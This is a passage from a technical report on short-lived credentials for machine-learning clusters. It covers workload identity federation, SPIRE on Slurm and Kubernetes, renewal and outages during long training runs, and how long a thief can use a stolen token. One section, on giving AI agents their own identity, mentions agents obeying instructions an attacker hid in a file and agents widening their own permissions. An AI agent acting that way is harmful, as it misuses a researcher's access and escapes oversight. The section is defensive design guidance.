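The SPIRE lifetimes, from SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, apply to the document that the job presents, and the Google and AWS lifetimes apply to the credential it receives in return. Both matter, because a thief who copies the token a job presents can keep exchanging it for new credentials until it expires. In OKD's example, that token lasts 24 hours, so a thief could have access to the bucket for a day, even though each cloud credential lasts only an hour.

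A SPIFFE document can be a certificate or a token. SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible, because someone who intercepts a token can reuse it. A certificate, like an SSH certificate, is useless without its private key. Outside services may accept only tokens, though. OpenAI supports SPIFFE tokens but not certificates, according to its *Configuring workload identity federation for SPIFFE*. A cluster can still use certificates between its own services.

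OpenAI accepts ordinary certificates from a company's own certificate authority. The job presents its certificate to get an access token, then has to present an accepted certificate with each API request, so a stolen token alone isn't enough. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* explains that the token isn't tied to one certificate, so a thief could use it with any certificate the organisation accepts. OpenAI also doesn't check revocation lists during the exchange, so these certificates should be short-lived too.

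### How a platform identifies a job that has no secret

A job needs a token to prove its identity, so the platform must first determine which token to give it. If the job had to present a password to get the token, the cluster would still have to store passwords. Platforms instead identify the job by facts it doesn't control, such as which machine it runs on and who started it.

On Kubernetes, the software that starts a job on a machine reads the job's namespace and service account from its specification, gets the matching token, and puts it in the job's files. Google's Kubernetes service instead provides credentials on request at the same fixed internal address that ordinary virtual machines use to get theirs.

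Turning on Google's feature for an existing cluster doesn't change the machines already in it. Until the administrator updates or replaces them, every job running on one of those machines can still get the machine's own credential. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion obtained cloud credentials from a machine in a similar way.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* sets out the process in more detail. SPIRE has a central server and a local program on every machine:

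1. The local program proves which machine it is on. On an Amazon virtual machine, it sends the server an identity document from Amazon, and the server checks this with Amazon.
2. The server gives the local program its own identity and the job identities registered for that machine.
3. A job connects to the local program through a channel inside the machine. It doesn't send a password or token.
4. The local program gets the job's process number from the operating system. It uses this to look up the job's Unix user and group or, on Kubernetes, its namespace and service account.
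5. It compares these facts with the registered identities and gives the job the one that matches.

Machines outside a cloud need a different proof for step 1. SPIRE can use a key in a security chip, an existing certificate or a join token, which is a one-time password that an administrator creates on the server. Join tokens work on any Linux machine, according to SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE*. They expire after ten minutes by default. A cluster that already signs its servers' SSH keys could use those host certificates instead.

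All of this depends on the machine's operating system being uncompromised. An intruder with root access can pose as any job on that machine and collect its identity. SPIRE limits the damage by giving each machine only the identities registered for it, but this helps less if jobs can run on any machine.

### Why Slurm is harder than Kubernetes

Slurm runs each job as the Unix user who submitted it. That is enough to protect files on the cluster, but a cloud service can't verify a Unix user ID. Slurm has no standard equivalent of the token that Kubernetes gives each job, so the cluster's staff have to add one.

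SPIRE is one way to do this, although its built-in methods for identifying jobs cover Unix, Kubernetes and Docker (which runs software in isolated containers), not Slurm. With the Unix method, a researcher's jobs all get the same identity if they run the same program under her account. Her job for a hospital project could then use the bucket permissions meant for her public project. Clusters such as Isambard-AI, which give a researcher a separate Unix account for each project, would avoid this problem. Telling projects apart by Unix group is a weaker alternative, because a researcher on two projects usually belongs to both groups.

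A site could instead write its own SPIRE plugin that uses a job's process ID to look up the job's project in Slurm. The plugin would give Slurm jobs identities as precise as those on Kubernetes, but the site would have to maintain it and test it after each upgrade.

Slurm also tends to place a job on whichever suitable machine is free. The administrator may therefore have to register every identity for every compute node, and an intruder with root on one node could then collect the identities of all the cluster's users. Reserving separate groups of machines for sensitive projects would reduce this risk but leave some machines idle.

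The cloud also needs the cluster's public keys, but many research clusters sit behind a firewall. Publishing the keys at a public web address exposes nothing secret and is more practical than uploading them by hand, which Anthropic and OpenAI let an administrator do. SPIRE's signing keys last only 24 hours by default, so uploaded copies would soon be out of date. Compute nodes with no internet access also need a route to the cloud's token service, such as a relay that allows connections only to that service.

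If the Slurm cluster runs on rented cloud machines, the administrator can simply attach a cloud account to each machine. Every job there can then get temporary credentials without a stored key. But the cloud identifies only the machine, so all its users have the same access. This may be acceptable for a group that shares all its data, but not for a university cluster.

### Model APIs

Training jobs often call hosted models too, for example to grade answers or generate training data. Until recently, this usually required a static API key. OpenAI released federation for its API on 26 May (*Changelog*, 2026), and Anthropic made its version generally available three weeks later (*Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, 2026).

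Anthropic and OpenAI both use the exchange described above. The administrator registers an issuer, creates a service account and writes a rule that connects them. Anthropic's tokens last an hour by default, but the administrator can set a lifetime from one minute to 24 hours. OpenAI's tokens last an hour at most.

Both also limit the access token's lifetime according to how long the token presented by the job has left. OpenAI's access token expires no later than the presented token, while Anthropic's can last up to twice the presented token's remaining lifetime. A job with a new five-minute SPIFFE token would therefore get at most five minutes of access from OpenAI and ten from Anthropic.

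Federation doesn't automatically narrow what a job can do. By default, a token from Anthropic gives the same access as an API key for the same workspace, so an administrator who wants less access has to configure it. OpenAI lets the administrator add limits to each rule, for example so that a job can send requests to models but not manage files.

A leftover API key can keep a job from using federation. Anthropic's libraries check the environment for a key before they try federation, and they use it without a warning. The job runs normally, so nobody notices that it still depends on a static key. This could easily happen on Slurm, which copies a researcher's environment into her jobs by default. Anthropic's `ant auth status` command, run inside the job, shows which credential the software is using. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses federation first if someone has configured it.

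Many groups will keep using API keys for a while, and they can now set those keys to expire. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI began letting users set an expiry date when they create a project key, and letting administrators set a maximum lifetime for new keys. Five days later, it began letting administrators limit new keys to those that belong to service accounts, limit them to those that belong to users, or block new keys entirely.

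These controls don't affect existing keys, so administrators still need to find and delete the oldest ones, which have had the most time to leak. Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy* also leaves existing keys unchanged, and it is off until an administrator turns it on. A key that expires after 30 days still has to be stored, and it isn't short-lived. For people who use Claude through Amazon, AWS describes a closer substitute for short-lived credentials: keys that a program creates from its temporary Amazon credentials and that last 12 hours by default.

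### Model hubs

Hugging Face introduced federation on 8 June 2026 (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). The company designed it for CI systems, which build and test software automatically, but it accepts any issuer that follows the OpenID Connect standard. A Kubernetes cluster that publishes its keys should therefore also be able to use it.

A job can get two kinds of Hugging Face token, both valid for 60 minutes. The first lets it write to only one repository, so a training job could use it to publish its finished model. Hugging Face records the upload under a system user, with a reference to the issuer and the job's subject. The second lets the job download gated models, which require the owner's approval or acceptance of certain terms, but doesn't let it write anything or read private repositories.

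Neither kind of token quite suits a job that only needs to read a private base model. The user token can't open the model, and the repository token would also let the job change it. The group may still need a stored token limited to reading that model. Larger organisations can pay for more control. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* describes service accounts that belong to an organisation instead of an employee, and a setting that blocks members' tokens until an administrator approves them. Hugging Face's *Token Exchange for Organizations (RFC 8693)* describes how a company's own systems can issue short-lived tokens for its members.

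### Why an AI agent needs its own identity

A researcher might ask an AI agent to find out why a run keeps crashing and restart it with different settings. The task needs only a small part of her access, but if the agent works under her account, it can also delete her datasets, publish her models and log in to other clusters where her credentials work. It may do something harmful because it misunderstood the task or followed instructions that an attacker hid in a file.

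If she shares her account with an agent, the cluster's staff also can't tell from the logs whether she or the agent deleted a month of checkpoints. Sharing her SSH key with a colleague causes the same problem. If the agent has a separate identity, the staff can tell, and can cut it off without locking her out.

The research group in the earlier example might divide access like this:

| Resource | Researcher | Her agent |
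|---|---|---|
| Training data | Read and add | Read |
| Main checkpoint bucket | Read, write and delete | Read |
| Separate bucket for the agent's runs | Read, write and delete | Read and write |
| Starting jobs | In `vision-lab` | In `vision-agent`, with a limit on processors |
| Publishing models | Yes | No |

The agent needs its own namespace because anyone who can start jobs in a Kubernetes namespace can, by default, run them as any service account there. If the agent could start jobs in `vision-lab`, it could run one as `trainer` and use it to delete the main checkpoints, so limiting the agent's own permissions would make little difference. On Slurm, it needs a separate Unix account for the same reason.

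The AI companies' tools support this separation but don't always require it. OpenAI lets an administrator connect an automated Codex agent to either a person's account or a service account in the company's workspace. A service account is usually the better choice, because an agent connected to a person's account gets that person's Codex access. One rule can cover several agents, but they then share an account and are harder to tell apart. OpenAI recommends a separate account for each application or workload.

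An agent can have its own identity and still depend on a static secret. In *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API*, a guide from the identity software vendor WSO2, the agent signs in to WSO2's server with an ID and a secret, then exchanges the resulting token for access to Claude. No Anthropic key is stored, but anyone who copies the agent's secret can get the same access. An agent running on a cluster can avoid the static secret by using the identity the platform gives its job.

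Narrow permissions will sometimes block useful work. An agent that finds a corrupt data file, for example, can't replace it and may sit idle until the researcher wakes up. Because it's hard to predict everything an agent will need, it's sensible to start with read access and a place to write results, then add permissions when a real task requires them. A person should approve each addition, because permissions don't limit an agent that can expand them itself.

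The agent must also be unable to read the researcher's credentials. If she starts it from her own shell on a login node, it can read her stored keys and tokens like any other program she runs, which gives it her access as well as its own. Running the agent as a separate job, without access to her home directory or environment, prevents this.

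## What happens when a credential expires during a long training run?

A training run keeps computing after its credential expires, because the processors don't need one. It fails later, when it tries to save a checkpoint or fetch more data and the storage service rejects the request. A run that lasts for weeks therefore needs software that replaces each credential before it expires, and a way to keep running if the service that issues new ones is down for hours.

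### Open connections, new requests and queued jobs

Most services check a credential only when a connection or request begins, so an SSH session can outlast its certificate. Cloud storage behaves similarly. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* describes how this works for presigned URLs, which are web links that carry temporary permission to read or write a file. A download that starts just before the link expires will finish, but if the connection drops after the link expires, the program can't restart the download.

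Some systems end open connections when a credential expires. Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to servers, has an optional policy called `disconnect_expired_cert` that does this, according to its *Securing Sessions with Client Timeout Enforcement*. Tailscale, by default, drops a device from the private network completely when the device's key expires, though its *Let connections continue when node keys expire* describes a gentler option that is still in private testing. A compute node that reached its storage over such a network would lose access to that storage if its key expired during a run.

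Storage libraries usually split a large checkpoint into parts and sign a request for each one, so an upload that begins five minutes before the credential expires can fail halfway through. In *LiveKit Egress S3 upload fails with `ExpiredToken` after ~80 min call* (2026), a user of the audio and video software LiveKit reports that it recorded a whole call, but Amazon's storage rejected the upload because the token had expired. The user asked whether there was still any way to recover the recording. IBM's *S3_21* documents the same error stopping a pipeline in a program that moves data between systems. A training script that saves to the same storage with an expired token would get the same error, although neither of these programs is a training library.

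A job's credential can also expire before the job starts. Suppose a researcher puts a one-hour token in her shell at 18:00 and submits a Slurm job, which copies the token with the rest of her environment. If the job starts at 02:00, the token expired seven hours earlier. The job fails at its first download, perhaps after the scheduler has spent hours assembling nodes for it.

A presigned URL made with a temporary credential stops working when that credential expires, even though AWS lets a program create URLs that last up to seven days. The job should instead obtain its token when it starts, as it does with workload identity federation, or the scheduler should keep the credential valid while the job is queued, as NVIDIA's Sybil does with Kerberos tickets.

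### Who does the renewing

In the simplest arrangement, the cloud's software library handles renewal by repeating the token exchange whenever it needs a new access token. The cluster therefore has to be able to reach the token service for the whole run. A firewalled cluster may need a relay for this, and the product described in Google Cloud's *Workload Identity Cluster Authentication* doesn't support a proxy server for the exchange.

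A script can prevent the library from refreshing a token by fetching it once at the start and passing it around as text. Environment variables cause the same problem, because nobody can change a running program's variables from outside. In *sccache + S3 on Jenkins (ECS Fargate)*, a user of sccache, a tool that stores compiled code for reuse, reports storage errors about 60 minutes into long builds. The build system had put temporary credentials in environment variables, so they were not refreshed during the build.

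On Kubernetes, the kubelet, a helper that runs on every machine, rewrites the job's identity token file. According to *Kubernetes service account tokens*, it starts trying to replace the token once 80% of the token's lifetime has passed or the token is 24 hours old, whichever comes first. It therefore replaces a one-hour token after 48 minutes, 12 minutes before expiry. It replaces the 24-hour token in OKD's example after about 19 hours, almost five hours before expiry.

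The program still has to read the file again. According to the documentation of rsyslog, a program that collects logs, a worker that keeps the token it read at startup works until that token expires, and then every lookup fails until someone restarts the worker. rsyslog now rereads the file at intervals, and if the server rejects a token, rsyslog rereads the file and retries once. Both methods are worth copying in a training script that handles its own tokens.

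Alibaba Cloud's *Resolve ServiceAccount token expiration issues in Kubernetes 1.22+* warns that old versions of a common Kubernetes library never reload the token file. Tokens on Alibaba Cloud's service last a year, so a program with the old library may run normally for twelve months before it fails.

The third option is for the scheduler to renew credentials on the user's behalf. This suits clusters where jobs wait a long time or use many different services. Research computing sites have used this approach for decades.

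### What the older systems still had to store

With Kerberos tickets like NVIDIA's, a program can renew access without the user's password for up to a week, if it renews each ticket before it expires. After a week, the user must type the password again, or the program must read a keytab, a file containing a long-term key that replaces the password. Someone running a 30-day job without a keytab would have to sign in again four times.

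Grid computing, which let scientists run jobs at many institutions, used certificates. A researcher typically held a personal certificate valid for a year and used it to sign a proxy, a temporary certificate with its own key, which was sent with her job. Proxies commonly lasted 12 hours, but many jobs ran or queued for longer. MyProxy, introduced in the early 2000s, let her store a week-long proxy on a server, where the job's manager could obtain new 12-hour proxies. The private key for her year-long certificate could stay on her own computer, but the server now held week-long proxies for all its users.

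In Hadoop, a system for storing and processing data across many machines, thousands of tasks starting together could overwhelm the Kerberos server if each contacted it. Hadoop's designers therefore had the user sign in with Kerberos once and obtain a delegation token, which all her tasks then presented to the storage system. By default, the scheduler must renew the token every 24 hours, and the token expires permanently after seven days. Jobs that run longer generally need a keytab.

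HTCondor, a scheduler that many physics experiments use, now works with the same kind of tokens as the cloud. *HTCondor Integration with Hashicorp Vault for Oauth Credentials* (2021) describes a version that relies on Vault, a program for storing secrets:

1. The researcher submits a job. The first time, a web page opens and she approves the request.
2. Vault stores the resulting refresh token and returns a less powerful Vault token.
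3. HTCondor's credential monitor keeps the Vault token and exchanges it for access tokens, which are weaker again.
4. The job receives only the access token, and the monitor replaces it while the job runs.

For later requests, a user's Kerberos login can renew the Vault token without a browser. HTCondor's *Credd Daemon Configuration Options* gives the default time between renewals, in the version it covers, as half the minimum token lifetime, so one failed attempt does not necessarily end the job's access.

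| System | What the job carries | Default or typical limit on renewal | Longer-lived secret that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerberos | Ticket, about 10 hours | A week | The user's password, or a keytab |
| MyProxy | Proxy certificate, about 12 hours | A week, the life of the stored proxy | The stored proxy, and the user's year-long key |
| Hadoop | Delegation token, renewed every 24 hours | A week | A keytab, for longer jobs |
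| HTCondor with Vault | Access token | The life of the refresh token | The refresh token, on the Vault server |

All four kept the powerful secret but moved it off the compute nodes, where other people's programs also run, and onto a server that administrators could guard more closely. Some HTCondor sites have since stopped using the user's refresh token. She has already proved who she is by logging in to the machine where she submits jobs, so that machine requests tokens in her name, using a secret that belongs to the site.

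With workload identity federation, the job's identity comes from the cluster, so the run can last 30 or 300 days without anyone signing in. The secret to protect is the cluster's signing key.

### Renewals on 1,000 nodes for 30 days

Suppose a run uses 1,000 nodes for 30 days with one-hour tokens, and each node renews its token every 30 minutes. That makes 48 renewals per node per day:

1,000 nodes × 48 renewals × 30 days = 1,440,000 renewals

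There are 2,592,000 seconds in 30 days, so the token service receives about 0.56 requests a second on average, which is a light load.

The average is misleading if all the nodes start together. A run that starts at 09:00 then sends 1,000 requests at 09:30, another 1,000 at 10:00, and none in between. To prevent this, each node can wait a random time of up to half an hour before its first renewal, then renew every 30 minutes. The requests then arrive at a nearly steady rate.

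The number of renewals also depends on which program does them. A node often has eight GPUs with a separate process for each, and if every process loads its own copy of the cloud library, there are 8,000 clients instead of 1,000. The month's total rises to 11.5 million renewals, and the burst at startup rises to 8,000 requests. At the other extreme, a single helper could renew one token and hand it to every node, which would need only 1,440 renewals a month. But all the nodes would share one credential and depend on one helper. One helper per node is a reasonable compromise.

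Random timing also affects how long a run can keep saving checkpoints when the token service goes down. Nodes have between 30 minutes and an hour left at that point, depending on how recently they renewed. A checkpoint of a large model consists of pieces from many nodes and is incomplete if any node can't write its piece, so the run may be unable to save a complete checkpoint after the first 30 minutes of an outage.

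With eight GPUs per node, this run uses 8,000 GPUs. Assuming each costs $2.50 an hour, though prices vary widely with the chip and the contract, the run costs $20,000 an hour and $14.4 million for the month. The cost of a failed save depends mostly on the training script. If the script logs the error and continues, the group loses nothing unless a node breaks before the next successful save. If the error crashes the script, the group loses the work since the last good checkpoint and pays for idle processors until somebody restarts the run. If the script crashes at 2 a.m. and nobody notices until 9 a.m., the idle time alone would cost $140,000.

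### One-hour caps and wrong clocks

A group can't always get a longer credential. On AWS, a program can use one role's temporary credentials to take on a second role, for example to reach a bucket in another department's account. AWS calls this role chaining and limits the second credential to one hour, even if the second role normally allows 12. According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, this limit doesn't apply to applications that get their role from the Amazon virtual machine they run on.

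GitLab's *Limit UploadARN session duration to 1 hour* fixed a fault in the program that runs GitLab's automated jobs. If a job's time limit was more than an hour, the program requested a credential for longer than the one hour AWS allows, so AWS refused and the upload failed. The program based its request on the time limit, so a job with a two-hour limit could presumably fail even if it finished in ten minutes.

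Spacelift's *Managing AWS credentials for long-running jobs* explains how customers of its infrastructure software can get credentials that last longer. If Spacelift's own servers take on the customer's role, that counts as role chaining, and the job's credentials last an hour. If the machine running the job takes on the role directly, they can last up to 12 hours. Spacelift also suggests putting AWS credentials in environment variables, but only as a stopgap. Under deadline pressure, people whose credentials keep expiring may go back to the stored keys that short-lived credentials were meant to replace.

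The one-hour cap is harmless to a training run that renews its credential at least once an hour, but it causes failures in programs that fetch a credential once and rely on it for the whole run.

A slow clock on a node can also delay renewal until after a token has expired. A library normally decides when to renew by comparing the token's expiry time with the node's own clock, so if that clock is ten minutes slow, the library renews ten minutes late. This is harmless if the library is set to renew 30 minutes before expiry, but one set to renew five minutes before expiry will keep using the expired token for five minutes.

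A server whose clock is behind may also reject a new credential as not yet valid. Kerberos tolerates a difference of five minutes by default, and Amazon's storage service rejects requests whose timestamp is more than 15 minutes off. Issuers can allow for small errors by backdating the start of a credential's validity. A sample SSH certificate in Teleport's *Configuring Break-Glass SSH Access for Disaster Recovery* is valid for 24 hours and one minute, with the extra minute at the beginning, presumably for this reason. Clusters should synchronise their clocks anyway, and monitoring should flag any node that drifts by more than a few seconds.

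### When the token service goes down

All three large clouds have had recent outages longer than the 30 minutes in the example.

On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon's token service in Northern Virginia returned errors and responded slowly during two 88-minute periods, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). A fault in the address records of a database that many Amazon services use caused the first. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, so a training job there could have kept computing even if it couldn't renew its credentials.

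Automation can make an expired credential more disruptive. When credentials expired on some machines in Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, Amazon's software treated the machines as faulty and tried to replace them. New machines couldn't start during the outage, so the affected warehouses stayed unavailable, and engineers restored the last of them more than 25 hours after the database had recovered. The same could happen in a training cluster whose health checks remove any node that can't reach storage. If the cause is an expired credential, the cluster should wait at least a few hours before removing the node.

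The longest of the three outages began as a side effect of a repair. On 3 February 2026, Microsoft was restoring access to files that new virtual machines need, and a large backlog of blocked operations resumed at once. These operations overloaded the service that issues tokens for managed identities in the eastern US (Azure, 2026). Automatic retries multiplied the load, and when Azure redirected requests to the western US, they overloaded the service there too. Engineers added capacity twice without success, then cut off all traffic, let the machines recover and readmitted requests gradually. Customers may have had trouble getting tokens for almost six hours.

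During Google's outage of 12 June 2025, requests could fail even with a valid token, so a static key would not have helped. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), from the ticketing company Ventrata, reproduces Google's report. The system that checks whether each request complies with Google's policies and quotas crashed around the world. In the largest regions, it then overloaded its own database as it restarted, because Google hadn't built in random delays between attempts.

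The table applies these outages to the 30-day example, on the pessimistic assumption that no request succeeded while they lasted.

| Outage | Duration | Time without complete checkpoints | Would a static key have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Virginia, October 2025 | 88 minutes, twice | 58 minutes each time | Probably |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 2 hours 54 minutes | The whole outage | Probably not |
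| Azure, two US regions, February 2026 | 5 hours 57 minutes | 5 hours 27 minutes | Probably |

The duration for Google comes from Google Cloud's *Service Health*, which lists ten incidents affecting identity and access management in 2024 and 2025. Nine lasted longer than an hour, and the longest lasted 6 hours 22 minutes. Most affected a single region, and the list doesn't show whether programs could still get tokens. Even so, a group planning a month-long run should expect an identity outage, if one occurs, to outlast a one-hour token.

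A token service can also be running but issue tokens that don't work. On 19 November 2026, Cloudflare (2026) reported that an update to its access service had dropped the subject claim (`sub`) from tokens for programs. Applications that check the claim strictly could then reject those tokens. Three weeks earlier, JFrog (2026), which makes the Artifactory package store, reported a fault in OIDC authentication for some of its cloud customers. Retrying doesn't help with a fault like Cloudflare's until the provider fixes it.

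### Keeping the run alive

The margin a run can count on is the credential's lifetime minus the interval between renewals. One-hour tokens renewed every 30 minutes give a margin of 30 minutes. Renewing every ten minutes would raise it to 50 but triple the number of requests, and no renewal schedule can raise it above the token's one-hour lifetime. A 12-hour AWS credential renewed every hour gives a margin of 11 hours, enough for every outage in the table except Google's, where tokens weren't the problem. However, a thief could use a stolen credential for up to 12 hours, so a group that chooses this option should limit the credential to the checkpoint bucket.

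Retries need the same care as renewals. If each of the 1,000 nodes retried every second through an 88-minute outage, they would send 5.3 million requests, nearly four times as many as the whole month of normal renewals. If each node instead doubled its waiting time after every failure, up to a maximum of five minutes, it would make about 25 attempts, for a total of about 25,000. Each wait should also vary at random, or the nodes will all retry at the same moment. The script should keep using its current token while it retries, since that token may be valid for another half hour.

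Saving checkpoints locally first protects against more failures than either of these, because it also covers outages of the storage service. Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2* describes a Kubernetes training tool that saves each checkpoint on the machine and uploads it in the background, mainly to avoid idling the GPUs. AWS's *Checkpoints in Amazon SageMaker AI* describes a similar arrangement, in which SageMaker copies a local folder to cloud storage.

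Most GPU servers can hold the checkpoints from a six-hour outage on their own disks. A model with a trillion parameters, at 14 bytes each for the weights and optimiser data, produces a checkpoint of 14 terabytes, or 14 gigabytes on each of the 1,000 nodes. Saving a checkpoint every half hour for six hours would take up 168 gigabytes per node.

However, the Red Hat tool keeps local copies in temporary storage that Kubernetes deletes along with the job's container on that machine, and any local copy on a broken node can't be reached. Writing a second copy to a neighbouring node or to the cluster's shared file system guards against this without needing a cloud token. Red Hat's tool also passes storage keys to the job as environment variables, so a group that gave it temporary credentials would have the same problem as the sccache user.

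During Microsoft's February incident, a training run that saved checkpoints locally and kept retrying its uploads could have continued through the night and uploaded its backlog in the morning. Microsoft wrote that customers could have done nothing to avoid or reduce the effects of the incident, which may be true of a company that was trying to create new machines.

The last resort is an emergency credential, which staff prepare in advance and use only when the normal system is down. Teleport's guide explains how to set one up for SSH. A program requests a certificate valid for 24 hours and replaces it every two hours, so the administrator has at least 22 hours left on a certificate when an outage starts. That would have been long enough for all the outages above. It might not be long enough for one like Microsoft's in November 2026, which *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas,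 2026) says lasted over 24 hours, although that outage mainly affected office services such as Outlook and Teams. Teleport advises administrators to use the remaining hours to set up another means of access.

Emergency credentials are attractive to thieves. Anyone who can read Teleport's emergency certificate can log in to every server that accepts it, and these logins bypass Teleport's session recording and audit log. Teleport therefore recommends investigating every use. The guide's sample SSH settings also turn off the check that verifies the server's identity, which makes it easier to impersonate the server during an emergency. An administrator who follows the guide should save the servers' keys beforehand and turn the check back on.

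For checkpoints, the equivalent would be a static key that can only add files to one backup bucket. Two senior staff could keep it offline, with an alert that goes off whenever anyone uses it. The key is worth having only if storage still works during the outage, and a group with enough local disk may decide it doesn't need one.

All of this needs testing before the expensive run begins. AWS can issue role credentials that last only 15 minutes, so a two-node test that uses them will go through several expiries in an hour and expose any part of the script that fails to renew. Blocking the nodes' route to the token service for an hour then shows whether the script waits or crashes. During the same test, someone should fetch the emergency credential and use it to save a file, because a key that nobody has tried since last year may no longer work.

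## How much does a shorter lifetime limit a thief?

A short lifetime stops a thief who tries to use a stolen credential after it expires, but it does much less against one who uses it within minutes or can also copy its replacement. A simple model shows the size of the effect, though real thefts differ from the model in several ways, most of which help the thief.

### How long a stolen copy keeps working

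Suppose a service issues credentials with lifetime T back to back, so that each begins when the last one ends, and a thief copies the current one at a random moment. The copy is equally likely to have any amount of time left between zero and T, so it has T/2 left on average. If the thief first uses it after a delay d, the chance that it still works is:

P = 1 − d/T if d is less than T, and 0 otherwise

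A thief may not use a stolen credential until three hours after the theft, perhaps because malware gathers credentials from many laptops and a person sorts through them later. By then, a 12-hour SSH certificate still works with probability 1 − 3/12, or 75%, but a one-hour token will have expired.

The table applies the formula to other lifetimes and delays. Fifteen hours is about how long the agents inside Hugging Face took to use a database password after it first leaked.

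| Lifetime | Average time left | Works after 1 minute | After 30 minutes | After 3 hours | After 15 hours | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 98% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | Over 99% | 96% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | Over 99% | 98% | 88% | 38% | 0 |
| 30 days | 15 days | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 98% | 77% |

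A static key works until someone notices the theft and cancels the key. If that takes a time D, a thief with a static key has access for all of D. An expiring credential stops at expiry or at D, whichever comes first. A thief who starts at once therefore has access for this long on average:

D − D²/2T if D is less than T, and T/2 otherwise

D varies widely. In August 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, described two simultaneous test break-ins by its own staff. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), defenders at one organization took infected machines off the network after 10, 2 and 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that the second organization learned of the break-in only when CISA told it.

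Suppose a cluster's staff could cancel a stolen credential within 20 minutes of the theft, which is a different task from taking a machine offline. The thief would have 20 minutes with a static key and an average of 19 minutes 43 seconds with a 12-hour certificate, so expiry would hardly matter. If nobody noticed the theft for 30 days, the thief would have 30 days with the static key and an average of six hours with the certificate.

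Cancelling a key can also take much longer than noticing the problem. In May, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor's employee had exposed CISA's AWS keys in a GitHub repository created six months earlier. The GitHub account went offline soon after the warning, but the keys kept working for another 48 hours.

### Early renewal and idle nights

Programs usually replace credentials before they expire. If a credential lasts T hours and a program renews it every r hours, the newest one always has at least T − r hours left, and T − r/2 on average. A thief who steals a one-hour token renewed every 30 minutes therefore has an average of 45 minutes to use it. For a 12-hour AWS credential renewed every hour, the average is 11.5 hours.

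The guaranteed minimum, T − r, is also how long a training run can be sure of saving checkpoints after the token service goes down. Increasing it to protect against longer outages therefore gives a thief the same amount of extra guaranteed time.

SSH certificates depart from the model in the other direction, because people don't hold a valid one around the clock. A researcher who gets a 12-hour certificate at 9:00 each working day has a valid one for 60 of the week's 168 hours. A thief who copies her files at a random moment has a 36% chance of getting a valid certificate, and a 27% chance of getting one that will still be valid three hours later. But malware can easily wait until she signs in and then use the certificate for the full 12 hours.

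### A terabyte in 13 minutes

Some thieves need very little time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes:

8,000 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 800 seconds, or 13 minutes 20 seconds

In the basic model, a one-hour token copied at a random moment has that much time left in 78% of thefts. If the program renews the token every 30 minutes, a stolen token always has that much time left.

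| Speed of the connection | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Most that a thief can copy in 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours 13 minutes | 45 gigabytes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 450 gigabytes |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes 20 seconds | 4.5 terabytes |
| 100 gigabits a second | 1 minute 20 seconds | 45 terabytes |

Making a token's lifetime shorter than the time needed to copy the model would not reliably prevent theft. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief can download at most 375 gigabytes in five minutes, but storage services generally check a credential only when a request begins. A thief who starts downloading every file of the model before a five-minute token expires may be able to finish afterwards.

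Limiting how fast data can leave the cluster works better than expiry alone. At 100 megabits a second, the theft takes most of a day, which gives staff time to notice the traffic. Expiry then helps too, because the thief has to steal new tokens to keep making requests. The limit has to apply to the cluster's whole outgoing connection, or the thief can copy different parts of the model from many machines at once. The limit also slows researchers with a good reason to move large files, so a cluster might limit only transfers from the storage that holds its most valuable weights.

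### Sessions that outlast the certificate

An SSH server checks a certificate only at login, so a thief who logs in just before the certificate expires can stay connected for as long as the server allows. The longest possible access is therefore the certificate's lifetime plus the longest permitted session, or 36 hours with a 12-hour certificate and a 24-hour session limit.

A thief with an open session can start further logins and file copies, because OpenSSH can run them through the existing connection without checking the certificate again. The thief can also give the scheduler a job that may start days later and run for weeks under the researcher's account.

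Ending every session when its certificate expires would close the first gap, but it would also cut off a researcher halfway through copying a dataset. A limit on total session length is milder. Closing only idle sessions is weaker still, because a thief can keep a session busy. None of these measures stops a job the thief has already submitted.

### Intruders who stay or make their own credentials

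Malware that remains on a laptop or compute node can copy each new credential as it arrives. With one-hour tokens, it has to send the thief a new copy 24 times a day instead of once. This gives defenders more traffic to spot, but adds almost no work for the thief because the malware sends the copies automatically.

Expiry becomes useful once staff remove the malware. A copied static key still works after they erase and reinstall the laptop, but if the cluster uses 12-hour certificates, the last stolen copy stops working within 12 hours of the cleanup, even if nobody knows exactly which credentials the malware took.

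That holds only if the intruder hasn't already created other credentials. In CISA's tests, the red team (staff acting as attackers) used a stolen refresh token to create a new credential for an application. According to Wes (2026), in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, the new credential survived a response that focused on the user's account. Resetting the user's password and cleaning her laptop would not have ended the red team's access through the application.

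The red team also exploited a certificate service that let any user request a certificate in someone else's name. IntelFusions reports that the team issued itself certificates for privileged accounts and took over the network, then found AWS keys with no expiry date. That service handled Windows certificates, but an SSH certificate authority could have the same fault. The authority should take the account name from the person's sign-in, never from the request.

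For an intruder like this, the stolen credential only has to last long enough to create the next one, which can take seconds. A useful rule is that no short-lived credential can create one that outlasts it. OpenAI's API follows this rule when a job exchanges its token for access. On a cluster, the equivalent is to stop users from adding static keys to their own accounts and require a new sign-in with a second factor before anyone creates a cloud key.

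### The refresh token is the long-lived secret that remains

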